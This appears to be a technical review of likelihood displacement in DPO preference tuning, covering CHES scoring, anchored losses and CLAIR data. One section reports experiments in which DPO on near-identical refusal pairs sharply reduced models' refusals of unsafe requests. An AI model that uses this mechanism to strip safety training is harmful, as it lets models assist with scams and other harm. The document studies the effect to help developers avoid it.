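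Moving the minimum to 1 raises the upper limit on each answer in the dataset from 37% of its reference probability to 100%. The answer's probability no longer has to fall, but it is not guaranteed to rise, so the name "displacement-resistant" might suggest more than the theory predicts. In experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR, SquaredPO reduced displacement, was more robust than DPO to over-optimisation and performed competitively on standard benchmarks.

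By the same criterion, chi-squared preference optimization, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, should reduce displacement but not eliminate it. With $f(t) = t\log t + \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$, the minimum moves from 0.37, its location with the KL penalty alone, to about 0.57. A chi-squared penalty alone would not work because its slope at zero is finite.

Less displacement does not automatically make a better model. Li's comparison found that none of 20 DPO variants reliably beat plain DPO.

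### What pushing down the rejected answer contributes

If pushing down the rejected answer also lowers the preferred answer's probability, the obvious response is to weaken that push. Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO does this by giving the two answers separate values of beta, and DPO-Shift does it by multiplying the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor below one. A weaker push raises $d_w/d_l$ in the gradient condition, just as a likelihood term does, but it also lets the rejected answer's probability rise more easily.

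Flex-DPO did better than DPO, IPO and SLiC on the mathematics tests. Yan and colleagues also ran a test on writing poems with strict rules of form, in which they held the chosen answer's beta at 0.1 and gradually lowered the rejected answer's beta. Performance stopped improving consistently below about 0.08, a reduction of only about a fifth, so the useful range was narrow in this test. They suggest that pushing the rejected answer down very weakly makes DPO similar to supervised fine-tuning, so it generalises less well. This was one sweep on one task, and they call for further study.

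In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the probability of paraphrases of the rejected answers fell faster than that of paraphrases of the chosen answers, although neither had appeared in training. This suggests that the model had learned to avoid a kind of answer as well as specific strings. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers doesn't directly teach the model to avoid that kind of answer. In their experiments, it also raised the probability of the rejected answers for a while, because they resembled the chosen ones.

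The ordinary DPO run also improved the model despite the squeezing. After four passes, its answers beat those of the fine-tuned starting model in 67% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 and 64% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The comparison left out degenerate answers, which makes DPO look somewhat better than it was. Even so, a model can assign less probability to the chosen answers and still write better answers than before, if the lost probability goes to answers at least as good as the chosen ones.

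## How near-identical pairs can undo a model's refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign when the answers that gain the lost probability are about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In mathematics almost any displacement is catastrophic, because only a few answers are correct. When Razin and colleagues trained two chat models purely to refuse dangerous requests, both refused far fewer of them afterwards, even though a model can decline a request in many ways and the probability lost by one refusal could have moved to another. They attribute the drop to the training pairs, most of which consisted of two refusals.

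### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to large numbers of training examples or tokens, or to the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues began with a setting simple enough to rule most of these out. They used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement. After light SFT on one-word answers, they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one chosen token and one rejected token as the answers. They repeated this with ten prompts per setting and discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so unstable training can't explain the results.

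| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

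The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. The lost probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" without a capital letter, when the two tokens had opposite meanings. When they meant nearly the same thing, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made it say "Yes".

Each of these figures is the largest fall between any two steps of a run, not the net change over the run. The chosen token's probability usually rose sharply in the first few steps and fell later. In four of the six settings, it was still higher after 100 steps than before DPO. The rise in Yes was also temporary. In the OLMo-1B runs with No over Never, Yes had gained 40 percentage points on average by step 5, but by step 25 the largest gain was 90 points, for "no" with a space in front. The loss fell throughout, so it could not show which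 phase the run was in. Ordinary preference tuning makes only one or a few passes over each pair, so the early, harmful phase may be more relevant to it.

Displacement also occurred in models that had not gone through SFT, and when IPO was used instead of DPO, although some of the drops under IPO were tiny.

### Which tokens gain

The explanation lies in the last layer of the model. At each position the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $W_z$, and its raw score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. To widen the gap between the chosen token $w$ and the rejected token $l$, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_w - W_l$. This changes the raw score of every other token as well. For any token $z$ other than $w$ and $l$,

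$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z) \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose output vectors point along the difference between the chosen and the rejected vector, and that difference need not resemble the chosen vector at all.

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how Yes can win. The first coordinate represents agreement, so Never, at (−3, 1), is a stronger negative than No, at (−2, 1). The hidden vector starts at (1, 6). Subtracting Never from No gives (1, 0), which points towards agreement, and one full step in that direction moves the hidden vector to (2, 6).

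| Token | Output vector | Raw score before → after | Probability before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 4 → 2 | 66.5% → 11.7% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | 3 → 0 | 24.5% → 1.6% |
| Yes | (2, 0) | 2 → 4 | 9.0% → 86.7% |

The gap between No and Never has doubled from 1 to 2, exactly as the loss demands, and the model now answers Yes.

Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster (or rises more slowly) the larger this quantity is:

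$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,l} \pi(z)\,\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

The first term measures how similar the chosen and rejected tokens are. The second measures how well the other tokens align with the direction of the update, giving more weight to likely tokens. Some other terms counteract both and never lower the chosen token's probability. One of these comes from training the output vectors, which the example holds fixed.

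Output vectors in real models are consistent with this explanation. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the output vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and a component of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component was larger in all six settings.

Ren and Sutherland offer a competing explanation, the squeezing effect, which shifts probability towards whatever was already most likely. Their analysis holds the hidden vector fixed, and Razin and colleagues prove that in that setting, with one pair of single tokens, the chosen token never loses probability. The example above doesn't fit squeezing either, because the least likely of the three tokens gains the probability. Squeezing may still matter in long answers, but it cannot by itself explain the one-word experiments.

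### A similarity score for whole answers

In a longer answer, every position has its own hidden vector, from which the model predicts the next token. Razin and colleagues show that the chosen answer's log-probability then depends also on inner products between these vectors. Products between a position in the chosen answer and a position in the rejected answer mostly push it down, and products between two positions in the chosen answer mostly push it up. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2. On average over 69% of the coefficients were positive across the three models and two preference datasets, so they simplified the formula by setting every coefficient to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

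$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors over the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the sum over the rejected answer. A higher score means the two answers are more similar. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition of Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, but with summed hidden vectors in place of the gradients.

In an invented example, the chosen refusal has two tokens, with hidden vectors (1, 1) and (2, 0). Their sum is (3, 1), and its squared length is 10. The first vector depends only on the prompt, so it is also (1, 1) for every rejected answer below.

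| Rejected answer | Hidden vectors | Sum | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another refusal | (1, 1), (3, 0) | (4, 1) | 13 − 10 = 3 | 0.75 |
| A longer refusal | (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) | (8, 1) | 25 − 10 = 15 | 0.63 |
| A compliant answer | (1, 1), (−1, 2) | (0, 3) | 3 − 10 = −7 | −1.75 |

The score separates the compliant answer from the refusals, but it also rises steeply with the length of the rejected answer, because nearly all the inner products in real models are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset). The length-normalised version replaces the sums with averages.

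To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in a sample of UltraFeedback, then took five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each group with DPO and measured how the chosen answers' log-probability changed. For every model, the changes followed exactly the predicted order. Displacement was severe in the groups with the highest scores, while the chosen answers became more likely in those with the lowest. They found similar results with IPO and on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

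They repeated the test with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a warning sign. They also tried the similarity of the two answers' final hidden vectors. Neither measure usefully predicted displacement, and the chosen answers gained probability in almost every group under both rankings. Shared wording does cause displacement in controlled experiments, but in an ordinary dataset two answers can be nearly the same to the model even when they share few words.

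This comparison leaves out a simpler predictor, the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers. Length might have predicted much of the same ordering, because the test used the score without length normalisation, and the pairs with the highest scores tended to have long rejected answers and short chosen ones. A long rejected answer also usually has a large gradient, which favours displacement. The percentile experiment is still better evidence for the score than the theoretical derivation, which treats each hidden vector as a free parameter even though one shared network produces them all, and which describes only the momentary direction of change.

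*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also occurs on held-out test data, where the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell.

### Training a model to refuse

The refusal experiment imitates the common situation of a developer trying to make a fairly safe chat model safer. Razin and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both already tuned to follow instructions, and 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusal behaviour. They used about 370 of the requests for training and the rest for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a general reward model chose between the two.

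Because both models already refused most of the requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, with one marked as worse for reasons that had little to do with safety. Most of the dataset therefore resembled the example of preferring "No" to "Never".

One pass of DPO cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on the test requests were similar. With 32 pairs per update, one pass is only about a dozen updates. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by an average of 48 nats in the Llama model and 59 in the Gemma model. Llama had twice declined to write an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email. Nothing in this training rewarded helpfulness, so the drop in refusals was not the side effect that often comes with making a model more helpful.

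Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings did not cause the damage. The learning rate may have made it worse. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and chose the largest one at which the loss ended lower than it began, which is reasonable when monitoring only the loss.

One follow-up result fits the explanation poorly. Razin and colleagues trained the models on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases. If probability simply moved to answers with the opposite meaning, training on the pairs of non-refusals should have raised refusal rates. The theory explains why the chosen answer loses probability better than it explains where that probability goes, and Razin and colleagues leave open where it goes for answers longer than one token.

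### Filtering, a likelihood term and better-separated data

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The second kept all the pairs and added an SFT term on the chosen answers. The third used "gold" pairs of answers from a range of other models, in which human raters had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal.

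| Training | Change in chosen answers, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in chosen answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 nats | −48.1 nats | large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO, lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | higher than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusals more than adding the SFT term did, even with the SFT weight that gave the most refusals of the three tried. The filtered runs still made the chosen answers much less likely. Most of the displacement remained in the Gemma model and more than half in the Llama model, but it had become benign. This is probably because most of the remaining pairs preferred a refusal to a compliant answer, so training made compliance less likely and the lost probability could go to other refusals. Ranking the two remedies by the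 chosen answers' log-probability would have wrongly favored the SFT term, because filtering gave more refusals but a lower log-probability.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the score itself. Five per cent of 370 pairs is about 18, fewer than a single batch, so under the stated settings the filtered run could have made hardly more than one update. Razin and colleagues don't report a run on a random 5% of the pairs for comparison. Too little training could explain why refusals did not collapse, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when more were kept.

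The CHES score also ranked pairs whose two answers had the same label above mixed pairs, and the judge model had already labelled every answer. A developer who has such labels could probably get much of the benefit by dropping every same-label pair. CHES would be more useful where no such labels exist.

The gold runs used a learning rate five times lower than the others, so they are not a clean comparison either. Other evidence suggests that training on refusals the model did not write can do harm that a refusal rate does not measure. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with human-written refusals as the chosen answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The model assigned the human refusals very low probability, and training towards them inflated its refusal rate and caused it to forget other abilities. The developers switched to refusals that the model had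 written under a special system prompt, and they report that these avoided both problems. Razin and colleagues took their gold answers from models rather than people, but did not measure whether the trained models also began to refuse harmless requests.

### How far the result carries over

Razin and colleagues observed the refusal collapse in two small models on one set of requests, and they do not claim that it is universal. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, later found nearly the reverse. They took pretrained models from eight families that had received only a general round of SFT and trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF, a ready-made safety dataset. DPO made the models much more resistant to harmful requests, even though it lowered the probability of the chosen answers, which they show for Gemma-2. The main side effects were refusals of harmless requests and worse answers in general.

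The two studies are compatible if the outcome depends on both the pairs and the starting model. When a model still complies with many harmful requests, DPO has many compliant answers to make less likely. When a model already refuses most of them and supplies both answers in each pair, the answers DPO makes less likely are mostly refusals. The problem could therefore easily appear when a model goes through repeated rounds of preference tuning on its own answers, because each successful round leaves fewer pairs that contain both a refusal and a compliant answer.

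A drop in refusals after DPO is not by itself evidence of displacement. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested DPO on Chatbot Arena preferences, which come from people's everyday comparisons of chatbots and do not target safety. It reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell by 9.1 percentage points in one version of a model and by 6.8 in another that differed in the last part of its pretraining. These preferences may themselves favour compliance, which could explain the drop.

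Filtering by CHES looks less attractive for general instruction-following. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B and measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a fixed baseline's, after correcting for length.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% |
| DPO, all pairs | 9.37% |
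| DPO, 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.13% |
| DPO, 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.16% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 4.25% |

All of these remedies did worse than plain DPO. The comparison is not fully matched, because Pang and colleagues took the plain DPO model from an earlier public release, and they were also promoting their own method. It is still plausible that the remedies do worse, since Razin and colleagues had suggested that displacement is often benign in this setting and had left open whether filtering would help there. Scoring 60,000 pairs also took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the 40 minutes it took to train on all of them.

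Pang and colleagues' alternative, MixDPO, uses DPO for pairs with a clear difference in quality ratings and plain SFT on the chosen answer for the rest. It reached 14.42%. This result supports Razin and colleagues' mechanism less than it may seem to, because two answers with similar ratings are not necessarily alike. In Pang and colleagues' data, pairs with closer ratings tended to differ more in meaning, as measured by an embedding model. They found this counterintuitive and attributed it to the embedding model, but two very different answers can easily be equally good.

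Keeping only a small fraction of the data is also risky for tasks other than refusal. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that discarding the 20% or 40% of pairs with the smallest reward differences worked about equally well however the differences were measured. Discarding 90% sharply reduced performance on two instruction-following benchmarks.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to filtering because it discards useful information in similar pairs. Their method, ComPO, runs DPO or a similar loss on only the clearly separated pairs. For the others, it makes small random changes to the model's parameters and checks whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update. A change that lowers the likelihood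 of both answers fails the check, even if it widens the gap between them. ComPO improved length-controlled win rates in several model families, and changes in likelihood on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement.

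## Why the best loss depends on whether the data are better than the model

A model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10 can get worse by learning from pairs in which the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use this example to show that a preference label doesn't indicate how either answer compares with the model's own. Every label in such a dataset is correct, but a model that gives the chosen answers more often replaces better answers with worse ones. Lowering the probability of the chosen answers would help in this case.

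Much depends on the model's other answers. Suppose a model gives the 8-point answer 10% of the time, the 6-point answer 10% of the time, and other answers the remaining 80%. Suppose also that these other answers average 9.5 points for a strong model and 4.5 for a weak one.

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Other answers | Average quality, strong model | Average quality, weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
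| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Chosen answer rises | 60% | 1% | 39% | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Both answers fall | 6% | 0.1% | 93.9% | 9.4 | 4.7 |

After training, the chosen answer is 60 times as likely as the rejected one in both outcomes, so the DPO loss is the same. The strong model improves only if both answers become less likely, and the weak model improves only if the chosen answer becomes more likely.

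Strong models are often tuned on answers from weaker models. About 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback come from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's comparisons of chatbots.

### Four datasets from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four preference datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with five different losses. After filtering, each dataset had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs.

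| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | better of two answers by other models | worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| On-policy judge | better of two answers by Llama | worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

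The off-policy dataset reuses UltraFeedback's existing judgements, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the on-policy pairs. CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions) prompts GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who must minimally improve a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copy everything that needs no correction. In one example the revision keeps the outline of Llama's answer but corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues threw out revisions that changed the answer's length too much.

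The reasoning behind CLAIR is that two independent answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and a preference label does not show which difference led to the preference. In the control, Stronger Preferred, GPT-4 Turbo also writes the chosen answers, but without starting from Llama's text.

CLAIR's revisions were larger than the word "minimal" suggests. The average edit distance between the two answers in a CLAIR pair is only 12% below that in an on-policy pair, which consists of two separate answers by Llama. CLAIR pairs are still much more alike than Stronger Preferred pairs.

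### A direction for each answer

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) is a family of losses that specify how each answer's probability should change, as well as the gap between them. D’Oosterlinck and colleagues tested two members of the family. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

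APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, so it suits data that are better than the model. APO-down pushes both down, the rejected answer further, and suits data that are worse than the model. Of the three outcomes that plain DPO could not tell apart, APO-zero has its lowest loss when the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls, and APO-down has its lowest loss when both fall:

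| Implicit rewards (chosen, rejected) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 0.127 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| +3, +1 | 0.127 | −0.22 | +0.07 |
| −1, −3 | 0.127 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

Both anchored losses start at zero. For APO-down, raising both answers is therefore worse than no training at all.

The gradients show how the pushes change during training. With $m = r_w - r_l$ for the margin and $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, one step changes the parameters by

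$$\Delta\theta_{\text{zero}} = \eta\beta\,\big[\delta(r_w)\,g_w - \delta(r_l)\,g_l\big]$$

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{down}} = \eta\beta\,\big[\big(\delta(m) - \delta(r_w)\big)\,g_w - \delta(m)\,g_l\big]$$

The function $\delta$ peaks at 0.25 when its argument is zero and drops to 0.10 at ±2 and below 0.01 at ±5. In APO-zero, the push on each answer therefore weakens as that answer's probability moves away from where it started, whereas in DPO the two pushes always weaken together.

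At the first step, APO-down pushes down only the rejected answer, because the two terms for the chosen answer cancel. As the margin grows, the weight on the upward term, $\delta(m)$, shrinks, so the loss starts to push the chosen answer down too. That push on the chosen answer reaches zero once the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen twice as far as the chosen answer's.

Pushing an answer's probability up or down does not guarantee that it moves that way, because the two answers' gradients can overlap. APO-zero's first step has the same direction as DPO's and half the length, so if overlap makes the chosen answer less likely after DPO's first step, it does so after APO-zero's too. But later in training, if the rejected answer's reward has dropped to −3 and the chosen answer's is still near zero, APO-zero weights the upward push on the chosen answer 5.5 times as heavily as the downward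 push on the rejected one. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, a ratio of 1.5 was enough to stop the chosen answer's probability from falling.

This protection weakens once the chosen answer has become much less likely. If its log-probability has already fallen by 50 nats and beta is 0.1, its reward is −5 and the loss barely pushes the probability back up. An ordinary likelihood term would keep its weight.

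### Results for twenty combinations

Each run made 18 passes through its dataset with beta at 0.1, saving a checkpoint after each one. The main test was MixEval-Hard, which takes difficult questions with known answers from established benchmarks. Its ranking of models correlates at 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's. Before tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version, 17 points behind GPT-4 Turbo, and 40.5% on the August version.

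The first table gives the change in points on the June version, for the best checkpoint and then for the average over all 18 checkpoints. KTO-pair is a version of KTO for paired answers.

| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | SFT on chosen | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 / −0.74 | −1.00 / −2.89 | −1.95 / −1.63 | +0.80 / −1.99 | +2.70 / +0.64 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 / +0.56 | +2.45 / −0.51 | +0.65 / −0.91 | +4.65 / +0.02 | +3.65 / +1.60 |
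| CLAIR | +0.55 / −1.68 | +2.15 / +0.79 | +0.95 / −1.63 | +7.65 / +2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.20 / −5.21 | +2.45 / +0.49 | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

On the August version, the averages over all checkpoints were mostly higher:

| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | SFT on chosen | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | +2.85 | +1.18 | +0.42 | +1.26 | +3.52 |
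| On-policy judge | +2.71 | +1.13 | +2.55 | +2.19 | +3.06 |
| CLAIR | +2.77 | +2.92 | +0.92 | +4.39 | −3.61 |
| Stronger Preferred | −4.40 | +0.50 | +2.73 | −12.02 | +0.16 |

The best evidence for matching the loss to the data is that which of the two APO losses did better depended on the data. On CLAIR, where a much stronger model improved the chosen answers, APO-zero beat APO-down by about eight points on average in both versions. On the off-policy data, where weaker models wrote most of the chosen answers, APO-down beat APO-zero by more than two points in both versions.

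The on-policy result is less clear. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count it as a win for APO-zero, which had the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the higher average in both versions. They note that the chosen answers here are only slightly better than Llama's usual ones, so the choice of loss unsurprisingly matters little.

Plain DPO was also second on the off-policy data, within 1.4 points of APO-down on the June average and 0.7 on the August average. Anchoring made a much larger difference on CLAIR.

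Two entries for Stronger Preferred look wrong. APO-down is nearly ten points behind APO-zero in the June version and twelve points ahead in the August version, possibly because the two rows were swapped in one of them. In the June version, the best checkpoint for SFT on off-policy data also scores below the average of its own run, which is impossible. Neither problem affects the comparison on CLAIR.

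Some runs produced extremely long answers. SFT on the off-policy data added 12,669 characters to the average response, and APO-down on Stronger Preferred added 10,001. SFT on CLAIR added 6,108, compared with 520 for APO-zero on the same data. The increase in the first run amounts to several pages of text, so many of its answers probably failed to stop. That run also lost 22 points on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline's to give a length-corrected score.

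The gain of 7.65 points also came from a narrow range of questions. Accuracy on trivia questions rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The 29,000 revised answers probably did not teach the model that much trivia. The training may instead have made the model more likely to give a definite answer when it had already learned one, but D’Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test this.

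### KTO's push on the chosen answer

KTO has an anchor of its own. The paired version in these experiments has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma(r_w - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}) - \sigma(\beta\,\mathrm{KL} - r_l)$$

where KL is the estimated drift of the trained model from the reference model. This quantity is never negative, so the loss pushes the chosen answer's reward above zero. The rejected answer's reward only has to end up below the same reference point, and it can do so while still being positive.

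D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use this to explain why Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did not need a round of SFT first, while DPO benefited from one. SFT raises the probability of good answers, and KTO already does some of that. But raising the probability of the chosen answers does harm when they are worse than the model's own. The results fit this account. In both versions of the test, KTO-pair had a higher average than DPO when trained on CLAIR and a lower one when trained on the off-policy data, though its lead on CLAIR was only 0.15 points in the August version.

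Two losses that both push chosen answers up can still give different results. In an appendix, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split the pairs into single labelled answers and compared the original KTO with an unpaired APO-zero, which fixes KTO's reference point at zero. On CLAIR, KTO gained an average of 1.47 points in June and 4.12 in August, while unpaired APO-zero lost 1.49 in June and gained 1.13 in August. On the on-policy data, the two were level in June, and unpaired APO-zero was ahead by 1.2 points in August. KTO took 40% to 55% longer to train because it has to estimate the drift.

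### Similar curves, opposite results

During training, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the probabilities of 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. The curves for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred look very similar. In both datasets, the rejected answer is Llama's own and starts out likely, the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and starts out unlikely, and the margin between them grows steadily. Yet under APO-zero, CLAIR produced the best model of the experiment, while Stronger Preferred made the model worse.

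They attribute this to how the two answers differ. A contrastive loss falls when the model learns any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. In CLAIR, the differences are mostly GPT-4 Turbo's corrections. In Stronger Preferred, they also include GPT-4 Turbo's habits of style, structure and emphasis. A model can widen the margin by learning those habits without becoming more accurate, because the margin measures only how well the model separates the answers.

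The SFT runs support this explanation. Imitating the chosen answers of Stronger Preferred improved the model in both versions of the test, so those answers were worth learning from. DPO used the same chosen answers and lowered the model's score by 4 to 7 points on average. The damage therefore came from contrasting them with Llama's answers, or from pushing Llama's answers down. On CLAIR, by contrast, imitation alone did about four points worse than APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not identify which features the models had learned, so the claim that these were irrelevant differences is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

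DPO does not fix whether the rewards of the two answers rise or fall. The curves also show that it raised both rewards in the first steps, much as APO-zero did. For the rest of training it lowered them, as APO-down did, and across datasets its test scores correlated most with APO-down's. Chosen answers also rose and later fell in the one-word experiments of Razin and colleagues. DPO's tendency to lower both rewards helps explain why plain DPO coped well with off-policy data, where lowering both answers was the right change.

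On CLAIR, the rejected answers started out much more probable than the chosen ones, so they remained more probable even after the model had a clear positive margin.

### Revised answers and near-identical refusals

CLAIR's success may be compatible with the evidence that pairs of similar answers can undo a model's refusals, because similarity was measured differently. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used shared tokens and edit distance, whereas the CHES score uses the model's hidden vectors. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not usefully predict displacement, so a pair can look harmless by one measure and dangerous by the other.

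This probably doesn't resolve the conflict on its own. A revision that copies whole passages probably produces similar hidden vectors in those passages, and Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' analysis of shared wording suggests that plain DPO should work poorly on such pairs.

DPO on CLAIR lost 1.68 points on average in June, while APO-zero gained 2.93 from the same pairs. APO-down, which deliberately lowers the probability of the chosen answers, lost 5.22. This order would be expected if overlap between the two answers lowered the chosen answer's probability under DPO and APO-zero's anchor kept it from falling. The preference label also meant something different in the two experiments. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were supposed to be real improvements, whereas most of the refusal pairs only ranked one refusal above another.

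The experiments show directly that APO-zero beat DPO on CLAIR in both versions of the test, and that DPO's rewards fell on held-out pairs. We can only infer that displacement caused the gap between the two losses, because APO-zero differs from DPO in more than its anchor. Its pushes also fade separately for each answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not compute CHES scores for CLAIR or try DPO with a likelihood term, which would have held up the likelihood of the chosen answers without changing the rest of the loss. On the August version, DPO on CLAIR gained 2.77 points, so any displacement in that case was not catastrophic. The researchers also did not test refusals, and APO-zero may not have preserved them.

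### One model and eighteen passes

All twenty runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, with one run for each combination of dataset and loss. The standard deviations that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report measure the variation between checkpoints within a run, so they don't measure how much a second run would differ. With about 1,000 questions, the sampling error for a single score is roughly 1.6 points, which is larger than several of the gaps between losses on the two judge datasets.

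The headline figure of 7.65 points is the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the same benchmark. The checkpoints in that run averaged 2.93 points, with a standard deviation of 1.98. If the 18 scores were independent and normally distributed, we would expect the highest to be about 6.5 by chance alone. The average is a fairer summary, and it puts the share of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo that the run closed at about 17%, rather than the reported 45%. The August average of 4.39 points is still the highest in its table, so APO-zero's advantage on CLAIR doesn't depend on picking a checkpoint.

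Eighteen passes are also far more than most developers use. Since DPO's behaviour changed during training, the losses might have ranked differently after one pass. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also judged whole datasets as better or worse than the model. In the off-policy case, they relied on the general reputation of the models that wrote the answers and did not score those answers against Llama's own. The preferred answer in a pair written by two weaker models may well be better than Llama's typical answer.

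The evidence that CLAIR is better than other datasets is also weaker than the evidence that the best loss depends on the data. On AlpacaEval, APO-down on the on-policy data produced the largest gain, 7.63 points, while APO-zero on CLAIR gained 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this test less, partly because its length correction is unreliable for models that never write short answers.

### Later tests and use in released models

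Later evidence shows that, even without an anchored loss, a model can learn a good deal from data worse than its own answers. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes a model that solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training it to imitate answers from weaker models cut its score to 46.4%, but training it with DPO on pairs of weak answers instead raised the score from 76.0% to 81.5%. This is only one benchmark, but the result agrees with the off-policy results above, where SFT did badly and DPO did almost as well as APO-down. Weak chosen answers seem to be harmful mainly with losses that always push up the probability of those answers.

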